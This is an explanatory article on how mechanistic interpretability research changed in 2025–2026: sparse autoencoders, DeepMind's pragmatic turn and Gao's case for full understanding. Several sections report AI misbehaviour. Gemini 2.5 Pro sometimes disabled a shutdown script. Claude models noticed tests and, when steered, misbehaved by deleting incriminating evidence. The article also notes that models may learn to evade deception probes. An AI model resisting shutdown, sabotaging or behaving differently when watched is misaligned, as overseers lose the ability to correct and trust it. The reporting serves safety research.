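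Sparse autoencoders stayed on the list, but beginners only had to write code that used one. Not having to train their own saves a great deal of money when the model is large. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Nanda said that producing Gemma Scope took about 20 million gigabytes of storage and about as much computing as training GPT-3.

As an exercise, he suggested making a small model sound happier. The beginner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, subtracts the small model's average activations on the sad prompts from its average on the happy ones, and adds the difference to its activations while it writes. Another language model then rates how happy the text sounds. This is the difference-in-means method, which had steered models better than sparse autoencoders did in the AxBench tests.

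### What Nanda called a fad

Nanda warned that people who had followed the field from a distance were often out of date. He wrote that the field had fads. Each was popular for a year or so, made some progress and ran into many limitations, and then researchers moved on. He said newcomers catching up on the literature might not notice that they had. He thought the field was at "the tail end of a fad" of incremental research on sparse autoencoders, and he expected this example to be more controversial than the older ones.

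He was criticising papers, including some of his own, that slightly improved the design of autoencoders, showed they could be applied to something new, or tested them on some task. He wrote that such work had made sense while autoencoders might still have transformed the field and each paper taught people something new. By his standard, yet another paper showing that autoencoders perform worse than a linear probe would also add little.

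But he still encouraged a good deal of work on autoencoders and related methods, including research on attribution graphs, substantially different ways of splitting up a model, and fixes for a known conceptual flaw, such as Matryoshka autoencoders. He was also happy for people to use existing autoencoders as one tool among several, especially when they did not know what they were looking for, which is close to what Peng and colleagues had recommended in June. He objected to projects with no better motivation than "what if we used SAEs for X?"

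The warning came after his advice on practice projects, where he told beginners not to worry about novelty. Under his guide, a beginner could therefore spend a week exploring latents to learn, but should not then spend months on a slightly better autoencoder.

Nanda was harsher about the older aim of reverse engineering a whole model into something people can understand, which he now considered "basically doomed". He again pointed to the long tail of minor rules and biases inside models, which people can mostly ignore if they want a useful tool but not if they want a guarantee. He said he had become more optimistic about interpretability helping with safety, because full understanding had always been a long shot and less ambitious work was producing results.

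### What he recommended instead

One of his main suggestions was to study "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw or a secret. Anyone building a lie detector, for example, needs cases in which they know the model is lying, and planting a lie provides them. Most work on sparse autoencoders had lacked a known answer to check results against.

Bartosz Cywiński and others built a simple example in a MATS project that Nanda supervised. They trained a model to play Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. The secret word never appeared in the training data, but the model learned to represent it internally because that was the easiest way to produce the descriptions. Several methods, including sparse autoencoders and some that used only the model's answers, recovered the word a decent fraction of the time. The team released the models, so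 a beginner could start by trying to extract the word.

Nanda also recommended work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave maliciously in general. One finding he praised, made using sparse autoencoders, linked this behaviour to latents associated with film villains.

Another suggestion was to have language models do the interpretability research. Earlier attempts had shown some promise, but by 2025 people could build basic agents that solved auditing games. Using GPT-5, one of Nanda's mentees took a day to build a working agent for comparing versions of a model.

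He thought the field was neglecting reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Most interpretability methods study how a model computes one token. A reasoning model produces thousands of tokens, each chosen partly at random and then fed back in, so much of the computation runs through the text. Researchers can study this without looking at activations by deleting one sentence from the reasoning, letting the model continue from that point many times, and seeing how often its final answer changes. For example, if the model answers "12" in 80 of 100 continuations with the original sentence but only 30 of 100 without it, the sentence probably mattered.

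### What stayed the same and what changed

The practical attractions had hardly changed. In 2025 Nanda still told newcomers that they could get results quickly, without much computing power, in a field that 99% of machine-learning researchers ignored. In his December 2022 guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, he had apologised for linking mostly to his own work, since few other people were making teaching material. He apologised again in 2025 for linking to his own work, but could also send readers to courses and literature reviews by others.

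The goal had changed more. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk from July 2024, Nanda said that models learn algorithms people can understand, and that the field's job is to learn how to reverse-engineer them. His 2025 definition covered any work that uses a model's internals to understand it, and he was happy to include methods that use only its text.

| | Up to 2024 | From September 2025 |
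|---|---|---|
| Hoped-for result | Reverse engineering a model's algorithms, perhaps well enough to rule out deception | Partial understanding that helps with particular safety problems |
| Sparse autoencoders | A possible breakthrough that needed better designs | One tool among several, mainly for finding the unexpected |
| Typical early project | Exploring latents or training a new kind of autoencoder | A steering vector, then a model with a planted secret or a reasoning model |
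| Simpler methods | Often an afterthought | The first thing to try |
| Practical appeal | Quick results and modest computing needs | The same |
| Competition | A few dozen researchers | A couple of hundred, and more applicants than other areas of AI safety |

The table simplifies a gradual change, since some people were asking for tests against simpler methods as early as 2023.

The competition gave newcomers a new reason to look elsewhere. Most machine-learning researchers still ignored interpretability, but it attracted a large share of the people entering AI safety. In his guide, Nanda therefore pointed newcomers to two fields he thought were more neglected: AI control (preventing models from causing harm even if they are misaligned) and scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people can't easily check).

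### The interview with 80,000 Hours

The long interview came out the same month and brought these views to people choosing a career. Nanda told Rob Wiblin, the host, that he had gone from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He had once seen a low chance of enormous success for interpretability, and now saw a high chance of medium success. He did not think the expected value of joining the field had fallen much. Such a shift can leave expected value unchanged, as a 5% chance of a result worth 100 points has the same expected value as a 50% chance of one worth 10.

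He wanted researchers to begin with the simplest method and add complexity only when it clearly helped. When a model seemed to have acted to preserve itself, his team started by reading its chain of thought and changing the prompt. This was enough to show that the model was confused, so they stopped and wrote up the result. He made an exception for people developing new methods, which may do worse than established ones at first. These researchers still needed to compare their methods with strong baselines, but doing worse than one was not by itself a reason to give up.

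Nanda also tried to correct how people had understood his team's March post on sparse autoencoders. He said he had written it "slightly provocatively" to help move the field away from them, and that people had often taken him to mean the method did not work. In the interview he called sparse autoencoders a fairly useful tool that no longer deserved so much attention.

Some results still sounded better than they were. Wiblin said that linear probes had detected harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time. Nanda explained that they had detected harmful requests from users, and that nobody had yet tried hard to fool them, but the published transcript still has the heading "Probes can cheaply detect harmful intentions in AIs". Nanda also gave a flattering account of Anthropic's auditing game. He described a race between teams with and without sparse autoencoders, but did not explain there that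 the team that failed had also lacked the training data.

When asked who should join the field, Nanda called it a "nerd snipe", meaning a problem so fascinating that people work on it without asking whether they should. He thought its good teaching material also attracted people, as did some researchers' skill at marketing, including his own. He advised people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected area, and praised a former MATS fellow, Cody Rushing, for moving to AI control. But he thought people varied a lot in which areas suited them, and encouraged them to try several and apply widely.

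### Nanda's stream and Sharkey's

At MATS, applicants choose a mentor's "stream", so the stream descriptions show what different mentors want. On his page for the Winter 2027 cohort, Nanda tells applicants to work out what still needs to be done to reach the position people want to be in when AI reaches human level, and then pick the parts they can study on current models. He welcomes any method that works, including reading a model's chain of thought. According to the page, he has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024. If so, his views began to change before the main tests of early 2025, so those tests can explain only part of the change.

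Lee Sharkey, who led the *Open Problems* review and now works at Goodfire, runs a MATS stream on better methods for reverse engineering networks. He considers reverse engineering one of the few ways to get assurance that very capable systems will behave safely in new situations. He agrees that sparse autoencoders have serious problems, but wants to replace them with a better method for the same goal.

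The main alternative from Lee Sharkey's team is parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey writes that the method has resolved feature splitting, in which one concept breaks into several latents, and has found computations spread across several attention heads. He also admits his team is not sure it has the right kind of description. A better one may involve curved surfaces in activation space, which could describe a computation more briefly than a list of separate parts.

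Nanda would have newcomers start from a safety problem, and Sharkey from a new way of taking networks apart. Neither mentor is asking for slightly better sparse autoencoders. Nanda repeated to 80,000 Hours his earlier advice that newcomers need only some basic mathematics, while Sharkey looks for mathematical ability that may include advanced topics the field has not used yet.

Their disagreement is narrower than it seems. Nanda's guide exempted a version of parameter decomposition from his complaint about fads. He told Wiblin that listeners should not assume he was right, and that he wanted some people to keep working on full reverse engineering, but fewer. He also thought it was reasonable to argue that ambitious research is the best way to find useful tools, since it had produced sparse autoencoders.

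Still, his opinion has been unusually influential. By August 2025, seven of the people he had mentored were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. Applicants to his stream spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice. In 2025 he told them that he would be more excited about problems close to his own interests, and that it was easy to waste effort on sparse autoencoders when a simpler method would do. Following his advice could therefore help them get a place.

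Other routes into the field kept sparse autoencoders. Students with no technical background in language models applied ready-made autoencoders and transcoders to a small model in *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, a 2025–26 project course at the University of Amsterdam's ILLC. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included work from its fellowship programme on a new "turn-averaged" variety of sparse autoencoder, and called the method a valuable tool. Anthropic asked readers to treat such updates like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

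### How the ARENA course changed

ARENA is a better place to look for a change in what beginners learn, because its exercises are free online and many people study them alone. Its organisers first wrote exercises on sparse autoencoders for the course's third run. After talking to Nanda and others at MATS, they published these separately as *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*. They greatly expanded them in October 2024.

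The guide had no immediate effect on ARENA. The course's sixth run began the day before Nanda last updated the guide, and still taught sparse autoencoders in the interpretability week. Some participants wanted that week's material spread over two weeks. The seventh run, in January and February 2026, had the same list of interpretability topics.

At the end of February 2026, Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, announced *New ARENA material*. He split the long set of exercises on sparse autoencoders in two. One covers individual latents, and the other covers how latents work together, including attribution graphs that students build from scratch.

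He also added a full set of exercises on linear probes, including attention probes, the kind of baseline that had removed much of the autoencoders' apparent advantage on longer texts. A new chapter on "alignment science" covers emergent misalignment, reasoning models and automated investigators, all topics close to those Nanda recommended. One exercise gives students a failed steering experiment and asks them to work out what went wrong.

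Sparse autoencoders remained in the ARENA course but took up a smaller share of it as the course grew. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, August 2026) lists 12 sets of exercises in the interpretability chapter, three of them on sparse autoencoders or closely related methods. ARENA said it made the wider update because methods in AI safety can become obsolete within months.

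The new material is not independent evidence that the field agreed with Nanda. McDougall and Nanda both worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and Nanda had spoken at the sixth and seventh runs of the course. Several exercises also repeat work by people Nanda mentored. But McDougall took most of the alignment science chapter from Anthropic's research, so Nanda's team was not the only influence.

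A student course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology treated reliance on interpretability as open to debate. MAIA's *Week 6* began with Amodei's case for interpretability and ended with Nanda's argument that it should be only one of several defences. The course expected students to be able to describe attribution graphs, linear probes and a newer method for putting a model's thoughts into words, but not sparse autoencoders.

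### How newcomers responded

In ARENA's surveys, interpretability was the favourite part of the seventh run for 15 of 29 participants. It was still the favourite in the eighth run, the first with the new material, but for only 9 of 26. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence of falling interest. Several participants also found the week too rushed, and some got through only about half of it. One person asked ARENA whether it should put less emphasis on interpretability now that the industry's priorities were changing.

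The older appeal still worked on Kaieda in 2026. Kaieda had introduced readers to the field with Claude's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, was working through ARENA's exercises on superposition and sparse autoencoders, and hoped to attend the course in London. One of Kaieda's planned articles was about why an autoencoder with zero reconstruction error may still be unreadable, a lesson researchers had spent much of 2024 learning.

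Beginners who replied to Nanda's guide mostly asked how to choose what to work on. One wanted to know how to tell whether a question was new or already obvious to experts. Nanda answered that this judgement comes with experience and that beginners should not worry about it yet. A recent graduate asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area, since everything they learned next would depend on it. The graduate admitted that they followed links from one article to the next and were convinced by each new piece of advice. Nanda suggested spending a weekend on a small project, which he thought was a better way than more reading to find out whether the work suited them. He conceded that it would help less with deciding which research would do the most good.

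## The pragmatic turn and the defence of full understanding, December 2025

On 1 December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which proposed a way to decide which research does the most good and called on other researchers to adopt it. The team had dropped its old aim of reverse engineering whole networks. It now wanted to work on whatever problems stood in the way of a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Four days later Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of the aim the team had dropped.

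### From a safety goal to a task for today's models

Safety researchers mostly worry about models that don't exist yet, so they can't test their ideas on them. The DeepMind team therefore works backwards. A researcher first sets out how a piece of work could make AGI safer, for example by letting developers check whether future models are aligned. The researcher then chooses a nearer goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they detect a test. Finally, the researcher finds a proxy task to attempt and measure on a current model, such as taking a model that behaves better when it detects a test and removing that difference.

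A researcher judges a proxy task by asking whether success at it would be real evidence of progress toward the North Star. Reducing an autoencoder's reconstruction error fails this check, because the team couldn't name a safety goal it would advance. Even a good task can stop tracking its goal. A lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for ways they could succeed at the task without advancing the goal.

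A proxy task can also be a simple test of understanding. Members of the team had earlier claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply with those requests, and it does.

Once researchers had chosen a task, the team advised them to start with the simplest methods, as Nanda had earlier, and called this rule "method minimalism". Simple methods are quicker to try and have fewer settings to get wrong, and companies are more likely to use them in products. The team no longer believed, as it once had, that looking inside a model was more rigorous than studying its behaviour. It said it would still welcome a very complicated method that did better on an important task.

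The team also lets researchers start from curiosity, but only for a fixed period. It aims for two weeks and recommends at most one extension, after which the researcher has to find a proxy task that tests the new idea. In one of its examples, a MATS project, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could continue from "Wait" fairly well, which suggested that the training may mostly have taught the model when to backtrack. They devised a test after forming this idea, letting the base model write and using the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

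The team called reverse engineering one bet among several and did not say it should stop. But it claimed that the next researcher to join the field or change direction would probably do more good on a task tied to safety. Its main reason was that researchers enjoy curiosity-driven science, so more of them choose it than its value warrants. The team based this on impression and admitted that it found it hard to tell whether reverse engineering was overcrowded. It also thought AGI might be only two to five years away and particularly valued work that would be useful within that time.

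### What went wrong in 2024

The same post contains the team's fullest account of its year on sparse autoencoders. The team had adopted them as a possible way to turn any activation into something people could read. In the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it learned little about whether they would do that, though it found that they still worked on large models and designed some with lower reconstruction error. Zero error would have been very useful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a somewhat lower error made possible.

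In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the next day, Nanda said the change came when the team asked what it could do with the technique. The probing tests of early 2025 then quickly contradicted one of its predictions. Other work showed where autoencoders helped. While using them to study why models make things up, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, also at MATS, found latents that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. The autoencoder had not been trained specifically to find these latents. Steering with them could make a model invent facts about something unfamiliar or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

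The team now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" and would have learned faster from proxy tasks. That is probably right, since comparing autoencoders with linear probes takes one decent autoencoder, not the several hundred in Gemma Scope. But the choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. The four tests of early 2025 all relied heavily on Gemma Scope, which was a product of the year of work the team now regrets.

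### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved when it noticed a test

The team's leading example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself before an inspection. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but over 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Its perfect score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in real use.

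The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how Anthropic's interpretability researchers tried to suppress this recognition. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to it. Ten came from sparse autoencoder latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. To get one of these four, the researchers took the model's activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted its activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction at every token.

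Steering with each of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. With some of them, it also began to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. To check whether any strong disturbance would do the same, the researchers steered with ten random latents, and the model never misbehaved.

Google DeepMind summed this up by saying that steering had revealed misalignment roughly 8% of the time. That was the highest of 14 results, most of which were between 0% and 5%. The researchers had also adjusted the steering strength to get the largest visible effect without making the model incoherent. The figure shows that the perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the tests, but it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use.

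Anthropic also admitted that it could not rule out a confounder. A direction meant to represent "this is a test" might also contain some of "behave ethically". Steering away from it would then remove some of the model's ethics along with its suspicion, and the experiment itself would have caused the misbehaviour. Anthropic thought this unlikely because its pairs of prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour. DeepMind raised the same worry in a footnote but did not think it explained the result. Steering may also have made the model think less carefully, since in one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually comes before such an act.

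In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, whereas Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in over 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero even with steering. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it noticed tests and partly because it had improved. Anthropic added that the model was not necessarily scheming, since noticing a test might remind it of its principles.

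The DeepMind team also counted the case against sparse autoencoders, because the best method used a direction from one pair of prompts. Anthropic's own account is more favourable to them. Its researchers had first used four of the latents to find that ideas such as fakery and fiction became more active on these scenarios as training went on. In longer test conversations, steering away from either the "fake or suspicious content" latent or the direction for fictional scenarios increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers set the strength of the two kinds of direction differently, so the experiment was not a clean comparison. Anthropic's account still fits the DeepMind team's broader view that autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for.

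The method worked less clearly on the next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Tim Hua, who had worked on similar steering at MATS, compared it with Sonnet 4.5 in notes on Anthropic's reports (*Tim Hua's Shortform*). He wrote that steering made Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but barely changed how often it misbehaved. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on scenarios resembling the tests. Hua guessed that Opus therefore depended less on noticing a test as a reminder to behave. A less comforting possibility is that Opus still noticed the tests and the steering only stopped it from saying so. Hua wanted to reduce mentions of tests to zero, expecting unspoken awareness to fall with them. Someone replied that this might instead make the model less willing to talk about what was influencing it.

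The problem persists. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

The team's other main example, which Nanda had mentioned briefly to 80,000 Hours, used no interpretability tools in the usual sense. Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems to solve on a computer and warned the model that the computer would shut down before it had finished them all. The shutdown script was on the same computer. In what looked like self-preservation, the model sometimes disabled the script, even when its instructions included "please let us shut you down".

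The team first read the model's chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. The team then changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini complied every time, and the team ended the investigation without looking at any activations.

The changed prompt is stronger evidence than the model's written reasoning, which can be misleading. If the model's main goal had been to keep running, a clearer instruction should not have made it comply every time. The result may not hold for other models. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team speculated that models trained for programming may treat the script as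 a puzzle to solve, but it couldn't check this because OpenAI keeps those models private.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind built a larger research area out of such cases. For example, a developer might find that its model has put a security hole in important monitoring code. The developer would need to know whether the model was scheming or made a mistake, with evidence strong enough to persuade other people. The team considers explaining one such event far more tractable than proving that a model is safe in every situation. It chose such goals because it thinks interpretability is good at producing insights about what drove a model's behaviour but weak at being complete or precise. It acknowledged that this focus leaves open what to do about a model that seems aligned but might be deceiving everyone.

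### Gao's case for understanding everything

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published on 5 December 2025, Gao defined the goal as fully understanding how neural networks work, which DeepMind had stopped trying to do. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. Nanda was among those who commented on his draft.

Gao compared the two approaches to two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can add lines that print a few values, run the program, and guess what went wrong. Each run gives only a little information, which may mislead. With a debugger, the programmer can stop the program and look at everything in it, and often sees at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thought that understanding a model's mechanisms would help in the same way with questions that behaviour alone can't settle, such as whether a model is scheming. Gemini's behaviour was easy to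 explain because its chain of thought was honest and a new prompt could test the explanation, but a scheming model's chain of thought might be dishonest, and a new prompt might not be able to test an explanation of its behaviour.

His other argument was about how long the knowledge would last. AGI will probably look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes would break it, and without that knowledge may get no warning. He likened relying on a method without understanding it to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears. The experience with Opus 4.5 illustrates his point. Steering had a visible effect on one model but little on its successor, and observers could only guess why because nobody knew the mechanism.

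Gao agreed with the DeepMind team that a field needs feedback, but said that ambitious work already had it. Researchers can write down an explanation of when a latent or neuron is active, replace its real activity with the activity the explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the model gets. They can also check whether a proposed circuit, a set of connected parts that perform one task, is necessary and sufficient for that task. He wrote that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. He took this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to measure progress, using weaker tests now and stricter ones later.

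Gao's tests measure understanding, though, while DeepMind wanted results on tasks and said that ambitious work should meet the same requirement as other work. Reconstruction error was also a measurable proxy for understanding, and people learned less than they had hoped from two years of progress on it. Gao's tests are better because they measure whether an explanation predicts what the model does, but they could still reward good explanations of unimportant things.

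### Sparse circuits and the circuit of 2022

Gao's main evidence of progress was a comparison between two circuits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the book to" with the indirect object, "Anna". The explanation involved 26 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, sorted into seven classes. Gao pointed out that each head has 64 channels, so the circuit includes 1,664 of them, and that it leaves out the model's neurons. Wang and colleagues thought their explanation was the largest attempt of its kind, but their own checks showed gaps in it.

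Three years later, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained new models to have sparse weights, instead of using a sparse autoencoder to make an ordinary model's activations sparse after training. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

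They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with everything outside the circuit held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's parts severely damaged the model's performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

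One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. An early neuron activates at any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the text ends. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and nine connections. Its parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, few enough that the researchers hoped people could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

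Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This can fail when a list is long. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket among ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the model closes it with one bracket. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit and then observed it in the full model. They could also fool the model by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list.

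Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers learned something from a readable model that was also true of ordinary ones. The result would also meet the DeepMind team's standard, since the team's examples of good proxy tasks include inputs built by hand to test whether someone has understood a model.

The comparison with 2022 is less fair than it looks. Gao wrote that his team could now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but Wang and colleagues studied a model that other people had trained for general use, while Gao's team built its models to be easy to read. Gao acknowledged this in a footnote and guessed that the method could be extended to existing models. His team spent about a day on each of three tasks, which it had chosen because they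 looked simple. The bracket circuit was harder than the quotation-mark circuit, as its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model.

The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They wrote that they could not feasibly use the method to fully interpret the most advanced models or to build readable ones at that level. They hoped to build readable models at the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and study them for patterns that recur in larger models.

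For existing models, Gao and colleagues tried "bridges", which translate between an ordinary model's activations and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code ends with a colon, had a weaker effect. They note that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the activations the sparse model uses in its own computation. The most ambitious programme thus still included the technique that DeepMind had stepped back from.

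Gao had conceded that parts picked at random from a sparse model were much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) responded by looking for explanations of single weights. Many of the nonzero weights in one of the models published by Gao's team had their own explanation, which was not the case in ordinary models. This strengthens the case for sparse models but does not reduce the compute they need.

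### Could anyone understand a whole model?

In the first long comment under Gao's post, a reader asked what full understanding would mean. The commenter thought the goal was unattainable if it required one person to be able to answer any question about a model, because a model absorbs far more detail about the world than a person can hold. Even with plenty of time for each question, the person could not be certain of an answer without showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model made it wrong.

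The commenter had also become less optimistic about the fallback goal of getting answers that are merely more reliable than those from simpler methods. When researchers switch off part of a model, other parts often compensate, so an important part can look useless. The commenter also saw little reason to call this fallback goal ambitious instead of pragmatic. They liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue, but objected to motivating them with something that was probably impossible.

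Gao himself had written that full understanding "might not even be possible". He and his team go further in their paper, raising the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit the whole programme. Christopher Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford, had answered such doubts that August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He compared the field with biology, reasoning much as Goodfire's chief executive did. But biologists don't promise to understand everything in an organism, so his comparison supports deep research better than it supports the goal of full understanding.

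A mathematician raised the separate concern that researchers might be able to explain a model's behaviour on each kind of text without having one explanation that covers them all, but nobody replied. Something similar already happens on a small scale in the sparse models, where some parts of a circuit have one clear meaning on the task but not on code in general.

The best argument for keeping the ambitious goal concerned what happens when developers act on what they find. Amodei had already advised companies to be wary of training models on interpretability's results. If a company retrains its model whenever a probe detects deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. One commenter thought this problem limits how useful any pragmatic method can be. With a deeper understanding, developers could correct the cause and might be harder to fool. The commenter thought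 the existing ambitious projects could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. DeepMind also wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, but it gave most weight to the first half of that period.

### When a proxy task misleads

DeepMind's approach works only if tasks on today's models resemble the problems later models will pose. One reader doubted this in a comment about prefilling, in which researchers write the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. The team had found prefilling remarkably good at getting secrets out of models. The reader expected smarter models to notice the trick, so success today might mislead researchers. The reader suggested training a test model to know about prefilling and seeing which methods still work.

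Someone replied that specially built models were acceptable for testing one narrow prediction, but doubted that exploring them freely would produce findings that hold elsewhere. They thought it was better to study real behaviour where it existed, such as Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. The reader largely agreed about exploration but still preferred specially built models for developing methods. The disagreement has no general answer, because an artificial flaw may be unrealistic and a natural one may occur only in the current generation of models.

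Yogesh's 2026 essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticised the programme on different grounds. Researchers can judge interpretability by whether it teaches them something about a model or by whether it improves a chosen measure, such as how often a model deceives people, and a method can do one without the other. Yogesh feared that when researchers try to do both, the measure will take priority, because "the number went up" is easier to show than "we learned something". Working with a model's internals also takes extra effort, yet the results have to compete with those of simpler methods, so the research that survives is whatever beats those methods, even if it explains nothing.

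Yogesh gave the example of a method Anthropic published in May 2026 that turns activations into readable text. The text can describe thoughts that the activations do not contain, and nobody can tell which part of an activation produced which part of the description. Yogesh therefore thought the method failed as an explanation and might also fail as a safety tool. Yogesh wanted researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving measures.

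DeepMind had partly anticipated this. It asks people who develop methods to compare them with simple baselines, but people who want to explain something need only make a prediction that could turn out wrong. The bracket experiment succeeded on both counts without having to outperform a probe. Yogesh is more convincing about incentives than about the written programme. A student who wants a result in two weeks will find it easier to report a better score than a better explanation, whatever the guidelines allow.

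### Curiosity and planning

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability as basic science in 2023, made the most widely discussed objection to DeepMind's post. He thought asking how a project will have an impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them, and requiring a plan to work within ten years would have ruled out their research.

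Ngo then widened the complaint to AI safety as a whole. He said that early researchers had hoped to understand intelligence at a fundamental level, and that the many who had since given up at least knew what they had abandoned. He worried about the next generation "giving up on it before they even know what they've given up on". He later added that this criticism was mostly about other areas of AI safety, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and arguing for new laws, and that he considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than those.

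Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that some people believe many modest improvements can greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that nearly all progress happens this way, so anyone who thinks it could work here should lean towards it. He named AI control and monitoring models' reasoning among the modest approaches that could make the difference between catastrophe and safety.

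Under this pressure, Ngo clarified that he wanted more science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He saw pragmatic interpretability as engineering, and feared that it would drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. He admitted that "given up" was too strong. Shah thought that much of what Ngo called engineering would count as science in any university. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether engineering could reliably make AI safer.

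A third participant objected that curiosity had been the main force behind AI progress until a few years ago, and so behind the danger. Ngo answered that AI researchers had stopped trying to understand thinking when they turned to building ever larger networks and improving their scores.

David Bau, who runs a research group at Northeastern University, made the case for curiosity at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability that December, and adapted his talk into a post, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). It compares interpretability with glassmaking in Venice around 1600, when craftsmen made lenses for spectacles. Galileo used the local glass to build a telescope, showed the senate how to spot distant ships, and got his salary doubled. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, without any practical reason, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thought AI gives people a similar chance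 to learn what thinking is, and that they should take it while the practical work goes on.

A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity was not idle, because he had long been struggling with whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and changed the post. The corrected story is closer to DeepMind's advice, since Galileo had an important question and an observation that could help answer it. The story also leaves out everyone whose curiosity led nowhere. DeepMind acknowledged that undirected research may produce the greatest breakthroughs and wanted some of the field to pursue it.

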